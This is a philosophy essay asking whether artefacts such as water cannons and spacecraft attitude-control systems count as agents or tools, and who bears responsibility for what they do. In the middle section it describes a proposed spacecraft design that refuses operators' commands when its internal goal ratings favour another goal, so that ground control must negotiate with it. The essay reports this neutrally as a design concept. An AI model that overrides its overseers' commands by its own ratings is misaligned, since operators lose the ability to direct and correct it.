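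He therefore proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps to determine a morally important outcome or action. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor in safe driving, while a pothole that happens to slow cars down is an accidental positive one. If a satellite relayed distress calls, its attitude control would be an intentional positive factor in rescuing people, and the sunlight that pushed the satellite off target would be an accidental negative one. If the jet from a water cannon accidentally broke a bystander's glasses, the cannon would be an accidental negative factor too.

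This category is about as broad as Latour's, and it includes people. But it leaves the word "agent" free to mark what distinguishes people from speed bumps. It is less clear that the word should exclude the spacecraft. Brey says that artefacts are not normally goal-directed and do not have beliefs or desires. An attitude-control system is goal-directed, at least in the feedback sense, so the case against calling it an agent has to rest on beliefs, desires and interests.

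Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, in another chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, also want to explain the influence of artefacts without calling them agents. On their account, the person acts, and the artefact changes her "action scheme", the range of actions open to her in a given situation, each with a certain attractiveness. A doctor who is late for her night shift can still drive fast over a speed bump, but the risk of damaging her car makes this less attractive. Artefacts can also add options. A water cannon lets a person soak someone thirty feet away, and attitude control lets her send instructions to a distant spacecraft and receive its pictures.

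Illies and Meijers suggest that one situation may be morally better than another because it offers people a good option that the other lacks. Peterson and Spahn object that an option nobody takes makes no such difference. If engineers invented a source of safe, clean energy that we knew nobody would ever use, the invention would not have improved anything. Peterson and Spahn also argue that only individual actions can be right or wrong, and that treating whole sets of actions as good or bad adds needless entities to moral theory. Illies and Meijers reply that a range of options is just a list, not an extra entity. That answers the worry about entities, but it does not explain how a list can be morally better or worse.

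Peterson and Spahn add that storms and volcanic islands change a sailor's options, just as a faster boat does. Illies and Meijers could answer that people decide which boats to build but not where volcanoes erupt. However, the artefact would then be special because of the people who decide to build it.

### Who is responsible

The dispute about agency has little effect on who gets the blame. Illies and Meijers argue that if a man and his pistol together form a moral agent, they should be jointly blameworthy, but nobody punishes the pistol. Verbeek replies that a thing can help shape an action without being a suitable target for blame. He thinks his view gives people more responsibility, because once designers understand how their products influence behaviour, they have a duty to make an educated guess about those influences and design accordingly, even though they will not foresee all of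 them.

Brey also holds that only human beings bear responsibility, though studying all the factors behind an outcome can help show which people are responsible. Illies and Meijers describe a second-order responsibility to ensure that people have good options. Peterson and Spahn see no need for a second order, because providing an option is itself an action, for which people are responsible in the ordinary way.

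Peterson and Spahn defend what they call the weak neutrality thesis, which holds that artefacts are never moral agents and never responsible, but can affect whether an action is right or wrong. For example, if a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, it matters a great deal whether there is a bomb inside. They also worry that attributing morality to artefacts could distract attention from the people who use them. Their thesis concerns only moral agency, so it does not rule out the modest claim that a spacecraft acts.

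An agent in Soltanzadeh's sense need not bear responsibility, since a die can be an agent but cannot be guilty of anything. He leaves open whether everyone who bears responsibility is also an agent, and there is some reason to doubt it. Suppose an engineer tried to sabotage a spacecraft, but the computer never ran her code. She would have made no difference to the mission, but her colleagues would still be right to blame her.

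## Cases between tool and agent

The spacecraft and the water cannon differ in so many ways that comparing only these two cannot show which difference matters. It helps to add devices with only some of the spacecraft's features. Six of the eight cases are the main examples and some familiar or easily imagined devices, and the other two come from research on spacecraft.

### From the cannon to the spacecraft

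The hand-operated cannon only turns a push into a jet. Suppose its owner uses it on a boat, where the waves spoil her aim, so she fits it to a mount with gyroscopes and motors. The mount holds the cannon in the direction she points it while the boat rolls, measuring and correcting each deviation as the spacecraft does. But she still picks the target and has to pump to fire the water.

A heat-triggered sprinkler is almost the reverse. In a common design, heat bursts a small glass bulb that holds back the water. This can happen in an empty building, decades after anyone last touched the sprinkler. But the sprinkler doesn't measure what the water does to the fire, and it goes on spraying until somebody closes a valve. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) say that a similar device, a motion-activated light switch, has only the most basic dimension of agency, a disposition to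 start one of a fixed set of responses to an outside stimulus. They add that we don't think of such things as having much agency.

Now suppose engineers give the cannon a pump, a motorised mount and a heat-sensitive camera. A computer finds the hottest spot in the room, aims at it, tracks where the water lands and stops when the spot has cooled. This device does everything the woman did, including choosing the target. The tube works as it did in her hands, so if there is an agent here, it is the whole arrangement of camera, computer, motors and tube.

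An attitude display uses the spacecraft's star tracker, gyroscopes and computer to calculate how far the craft is from its target attitude. But it only shows the result to an astronaut, who turns the craft by hand. Chai and Railton say that people don't typically consider programs that recognise handwritten digits to be agents, because they only predict and classify. The same seems true of the display. An engineer could turn it into an attitude-control system by adding a control rule and connecting the computer to the wheels.

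### A spacecraft that can refuse a command

Ordinary attitude control accepts any target its operators send. Wan, Braspenning and Vreeswijk, in *Limits to Ground Control in Autonomous Spacecraft*, propose a craft that would not always do so. They were dissatisfied with a European Space Agency plan for spacecraft to continue their missions after losing contact with the ground. Under that plan, people on the ground would write the whole schedule and the craft would only fill in details. Controllers could also bypass the craft's onboard manager and command the instruments directly.

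Wan and colleagues base their own design on feedback loops. A single loop, such as the one-axis controller, cannot change its own target, and if its corrections aren't working, it can only make them stronger. The design therefore arranges many loops in layers, so that a higher loop can give a lower one a different target when the first is out of reach. The top layer contains a few primitive goals that the craft can never change. The craft evaluates every other goal by how well that goal serves a higher one, but the primitive goals have no higher goal to serve, so any change to them would be arbitrary and might lead the craft to destroy itself.

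The craft judges commands from the ground in the same way. It gives a goal a higher rating, E, the more completely that goal carries out a higher one and the more important the higher one is. In simplified form, a new goal g′ replaces the present goal g only if

E(g′) > E(g)

A new goal that doesn't replace anything has to increase the total of all the ratings. For example, suppose the craft is recharging with its panels towards the Sun, a goal it rates at 8. If its operators tell it to turn away and photograph a moon, which it rates at 5, it refuses. (These figures are invented.) Wan and colleagues conclude that ground control would have to cooperate with such a craft instead of simply commanding it.

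In this respect the craft is more like a competent crew member than like ordinary attitude control. But people supply its primitive goals, so Wan and colleagues consider it at best "quasi-autonomous", meaning that it works in the way an autonomous agent would. They think this is true of anything with a designer, since even a designer who gave an agent random goals would have a reason for doing so. That argument is weak. Someone who throws dice to choose a holiday destination has a reason for throwing them, but her reason doesn't determine where she goes.

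### A language model at the controls

*SpaceMind* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for approaching and inspecting satellites. At each step, a language model that can also interpret images receives a camera picture and usually a distance reading, then calls a function such as "set_attitude" or "set_position". The program carries out the command, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

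The model can change how it behaves between runs without being retrained. After each run it reviews what happened and may write new instructions for itself, which the program adds to its prompt for the next run. An automatic check rejects instructions that could override safety rules, and people can read, edit or remove the rest.

Wu and colleagues ran the program 174 times in simulation and 18 times in a laboratory with a wheeled robot and model satellites, but it has not flown in space. In the main simulated trials, it reached its target in 28 of 30 attempts from good starting conditions, but in only 19 of 60 when the camera exposure was wrong and the craft started out of position. The instructions the program wrote for itself helped in four of six groups of trials. In one group, the inspection score rose from 12 to 59 out of 100, but in another the program failed five times at a search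 it had previously completed.

The model can also deliberate to different degrees. In the simplest mode, it chooses an action directly. In the most elaborate mode, which looks most like human decision-making, it proposes three actions, predicts the outcome and risks of each, and picks one. Only this mode found an out-of-view target from bad starting conditions, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. When the target was already in view, choosing directly worked better. It succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for the most elaborate mode.

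### Where the criteria part

The table applies the six criteria to all eight cases. "Acting for someone" requires a built-in purpose and the ability to run without a user. "Beliefs and desires" refers to Davidson's version of the standard conception, and "goals of its own" means goals that serve the system's own maintenance.

| Case | Acting for someone | Beliefs and desires | Feedback | Goals of its own | Predictive gain | Impact |
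|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-operated cannon | No | No | No | No | None | Yes |
| Cannon on a steadying mount | Steadying only | No | Yes | No | Slight | Yes |
| Sprinkler | Yes | No | No | No | None | Yes |
| Fire-finding cannon | Yes | No | Yes | No | Some | Yes |
| Attitude display | Reporting only | No | No | No | None | If someone relies on it |
| Attitude control | Yes | No | Yes | No | Slight | Yes |
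| Spacecraft that can refuse | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No | Large | Yes |
| SpaceMind | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Large | Yes |

The requirement of self-maintenance rules out every device in the series and the impact criterion rules out hardly anything, so neither helps much in deciding where in the series agency begins. People who hold these views could reply that agency doesn't begin anywhere in the series.

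The sprinkler and the steadying mount each have only one of two features, acting for someone and feedback. The sprinkler runs without a user but never checks its results, while the mount constantly checks its results but always has a user present. Few people would readily call either an agent, which suggests that neither feature is enough by itself. The fire-finding cannon and attitude control have both.

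Ordinary attitude control ranks close to the mount on predictive gain, because engineers can predict both perfectly well from the control rule. A craft that can refuse commands ranks much higher, even if it has the same wheels and thrusters as an ordinary one, because an operator can best predict whether it will accept a command by considering what it is trying to achieve.

The entries in the column for beliefs and desires depend heavily on how we understand mental states. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, assumes functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in a brain or a computer. He takes three conditions for agency from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent needs states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to intervene when the two don't match.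 Köhler notes that these conditions are easy to satisfy. An attitude-control system seems to satisfy them with a sensor reading, a stored target and a control rule. So does the steadying mount, but the display doesn't, because it never intervenes.

On this reading, the column for beliefs and desires would be almost the same as the column for feedback. Distinguishing them would require a stricter test for beliefs, such as one based on Anscombe and Davidson's emphasis on reasoning.

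### Dung's five dimensions

A single yes or no may leave out too much. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes describing each system by its position on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimal level, a system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and keeps to them despite disturbances. This makes it useful to describe the system as having goals. A pocket calculator fails because there is no state it keeps returning to. At a higher level, the system represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses this to choose an action.
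- **Autonomy.** The system can start behaving without someone deliberately activating it. Dung calls a television a mere tool because it cannot. High autonomy also requires the system to rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- **Direct impact**, which Dung calls efficacy. A system has none if it only gives information to a person, who then acts on it. It has a low degree if a person supervises and corrects it, and a high degree if it acts on the physical world without help or monitoring.
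- **Long-term planning.** The system does one thing because it makes another possible later. This counts only if the system has learned the connection.
- **Acting for reasons.** A system does this if it has beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to do it.

Goal-directedness is the basic dimension. A robot that chose its movements at random might be active and affect its surroundings, but Dung holds that something without goals scores nothing on the other four dimensions and is not an agent. He does not profile spacecraft or water cannons, but his definitions give roughly these results:

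| Dimension | Attitude control | Water cannon |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it returns to its target after a disturbance. | None: it returns to no particular state. |
| Autonomy | Minimal: it starts each correction itself but learns nothing. | None: it needs a person for every shot. |
| Direct impact | Low to high: it turns the craft itself, but people monitor it from a distance. | None: it has no goals to pursue. |
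| Long-term planning | None: engineers fixed its responses. | None |
| Acting for reasons | None: it cannot reflect on anything. | None |

The spacecraft's score for goal-directedness, on which its other scores depend, is less certain than it looks because Dung's definition and his test give different results. He defines minimal goal-directedness by whether attributing goals to a system is useful, and engineers gain very little by attributing goals to an attitude controller. But by his test, a system qualifies if its behaviour serves to repeatedly seek out certain states, and attitude control easily passes. A door with a spring closer arguably passes too, which is a reason to prefer his definition to his test.

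If the spacecraft does pass, its profile is much like that of a bacterium, since Dung thinks all living things have at least a minimal form of the same three dimensions. Barandiaran, by contrast, considers the bacterium a clear case of an agent, but not machines. Dung deliberately sets that difference aside. He wants an account that allows agents of any origin and material, and he assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because an account that ruled them out could not be used to describe how artificial systems differ. This assumption makes sense for comparing machines, but it means a machine's score is not evidence against someone who thinks no machine can be an agent.

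The dimensions also explain why the attitude display is not an agent, which is that it does not seek any state. Its inability to turn the craft would not by itself rule out agency. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, still has goals and, as Dung points out, is still an agent despite having almost no direct impact.

### Do degrees settle the question?

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Attitude control therefore has more agency than the water cannon. Neither SpaceMind nor attitude control has more agency overall, because each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. SpaceMind can compare predicted outcomes and learn from its mistakes, so it scores higher on goal-directedness and probably on planning. However, it waits for someone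 to give it a task, and most of its runs took place in a simulation, which Dung counts as only a low degree of direct impact.

The result depends on the choice of dimensions, though, and other researchers choose differently. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including representation, expectation and learning. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* uses eight dimensions, including embodiment, meaning having a physical body in an environment. A water cannon scores zero on every dimension on Dung's list, but it would presumably score a little for embodiment on Crook's, although it perceives nothing.

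Crook describes modern AI systems as "neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents". The main example is a video recommendation program. It pursues its objective very effectively and learns fairly well, but it has no body to move and acts only when a user prompts it. Attitude control, by contrast, moves a body without prompting but learns nothing.

Crook also distinguishes the features by which people recognise an agent from those that make an agent hard to deal with. People look for features such as a body, self-propelled movement and a steady aim. Agents are hard to deal with partly because they learn quickly and behave flexibly. A spacecraft has the features people look for, which may explain why it seems so much like an agent even though its operators have no trouble getting it to do what they want.

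Describing agency in degrees still requires a yes-or-no judgement about whether something is an agent at all. Dung sets a lower limit: anything without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. Baker, who thought an agent must have a first-person perspective, would say that something could score well on most of these dimensions and still have no agency. People who disagree about the criteria for agency will also disagree about which dimensions to measure, so degrees settle the matter only for those who already agree on what agency consists of.

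### Things, tools, agents and partners

Designers are interested in the cases in between for a different reason. People may treat the same object as a tool at one moment and as an agent the next. Rozendaal, van Beek and colleagues (2020) study this in *Shift and Blend* with what they call a tool-agent spectrum, which has two scales. One measures how far people experience an object as serving their intentions, and the other measures how far they experience it as having its own. An object is a thing if it seems to do neither, a tool if it seems only to serve people's intentions, an agent if it seems only to have its own, and a partner if it seems to do both.

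Rozendaal and colleagues interviewed six visually impaired people and a guide-dog trainer. They also tested BagSight, a backpack that shifts on the wearer's back by tightening and loosening its straps. Its sensors and motor make it move away from obstacles and towards light. Sixteen students tried it, some of the time blindfolded and listening to recorded fireworks that suggested a party. One student called the backpack an obstacle detector, and another said it "wanted to go to the fireworks".

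The guide dogs also moved between the categories of tool and agent. One person described his dog as an instrument, but a dog that ran off to eat bread in a garden was plainly following its own intentions. A dog that refuses to cross a dangerous road disobeys its owner but also helps him. The spacecraft that can refuse commands would do the same for its operators if it refused an order that would have drained its battery.

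In this scheme, the water cannon is a tool while it works and may become a mere thing when the piston jams. Attitude control is probably also a tool until the craft enters safe mode and stops following its schedule. Its operators might then feel they are dealing with an agent.

These categories describe how people experience objects, so they cannot show which objects are agents. BagSight's behaviour is very simple, and a student who said it was afraid of obstacles may not have meant this literally. The students were all sighted, and most were studying engineering or design, so other users might react differently. Still, the scheme allows an object to be both an agent and a tool, whereas the phrase "agent or tool" wrongly suggests that it must be one or the other.

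### Using an agent as a tool

Like the sheepdog, a guide dog can be both a tool and an agent, because "tool" names a role, while "agent" usually names a kind of thing. A coin becomes a screwdriver when somebody tightens a screw with it and stops being one when she puts it back in her purse, though the coin itself has not changed. The dog can act whether or not it is wearing its harness.

But "agent" can also name a role. An estate agent, for example, stops being one when she retires. Johnson and Noorman use the word in this sense, and Soltanzadeh's die is also an agent in this sense. So the question "agent or tool?" can be about what a device can do, or about whether a person uses it to do a task or hands the task over to it. The water cannon and the spacecraft differ in both respects.

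SpaceMind adds a third usage, from software engineering, in which a program like this is called an agent and the functions it calls are its tools. On a real spacecraft, "set_attitude" would presumably send a command to an attitude-control system, which would carry it out by feedback. The attitude control would then be the program's tool, but it could still be an agent too. It may not be the program's tool in the ordinary sense, which requires a user with ends of their own. If SpaceMind has no ends, its operators use the attitude control through the program.

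Researchers now often say which sense of "agent" they mean. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a May 2026 symposium held by IVADO, a Canadian AI consortium. One speaker, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, said that computer scientists typically mean a system that performs goal-directed tasks using external tools, reasoning and real-time information. He suggested that for philosophers, an agent pursues its own ends. SpaceMind is an agent in the computer scientists' sense, but people assign its tasks.

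Other speakers disagreed about how much this matters. Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal, intentional and rational agency, and thought it better to ask which capacities a system has than whether it is "really" an agent. He also warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than people, whose aims depend heavily on biology and upbringing. Anandi Hattiangadi said that language models are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in language. Barandiaran, applying his own three conditions, called current AI "intelligence without agency".

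Chai and Railton (updated July 2026) are more willing to count simple systems as agents. They compare a robotic vacuum cleaner, which maps a room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty, with a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle. They see little reason to deny either of them "some title to being an agent", provided we remember how limited it is. An attitude-control system has about as good a claim to being an agent as the vacuum cleaner, except that it doesn't learn.

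### Responsibility for supervised agents

If a tool can also be an agent, we need to know who is responsible for what it does. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, distinguishes several levels of agency. A basic agent pursues a goal on the basis of representations, within some limited area. His example, taken from Pettit, is a robot that moves around a room, looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A principled agent also follows rules about how it may pursue its goal. A supervised agent does this under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism of what it does, and either change its behaviour or defend itself.

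Attitude control is at least a basic agent by these definitions. It becomes a principled one if engineers add a rule such as never pointing the camera at the Sun. Its operators also supervise it, though when the probe is distant they learn of a mistake only hours later. The craft that can refuse commands is less deferential, but it is still not a responsible agent, since it compares ratings and cannot understand anyone's objection to them.

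Nyholm argues that self-driving cars and military robots don't act independently, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. In his view, the people and the machine act together, with the people in charge. Köhler reports that Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible.

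Köhler agrees that such machines are supervised agents, but denies that they act together with their supervisors. Supervision isn't enough to make two agents partners, just as two people who happen to walk side by side aren't going for a walk together. He thinks current AI lacks the capacities that acting together requires. In his view, people who deploy these machines are using agents as instruments, as they sometimes use animals, and are responsible in the same way that a man who sets his dog on a neighbour is to blame when it bites.

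Köhler's description fits attitude control better, since the system has no representation of its operators, let alone of a goal shared with them. Nyholm's description is more plausible for the craft that can refuse. Wan and colleagues imagine this craft and ground control exchanging goals and information to make joint plans, although exchanging data may not amount to acting together.

Either way, people are responsible, but what they are responsible for changes along the series. The woman with the hand-operated cannon chooses every shot and has to answer for each one. Suppose she installs the fire-finding cannon in her dining room and it soaks a guest carrying a birthday cake. She is responsible for putting the device where people light candles, even though she did not choose that shot. Not knowing where it would aim would not excuse her because, as Nyholm points out, someone who knowingly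 uses dangerous equipment that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many people are involved. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies to Nyholm that gaps in responsibility can remain if several people contribute to what a machine does without obviously collaborating. Suppose one company decides how a spacecraft rates its goals, another supplies a faulty battery sensor, and a third operates the craft. The operators order it to avoid debris, but the sensor wrongly reports that the battery is almost empty, so the craft rejects the command and the debris destroys it. Each company might reasonably say that its part would have done no harm without the others. Calling the spacecraft a tool would not make the blame easier to divide.
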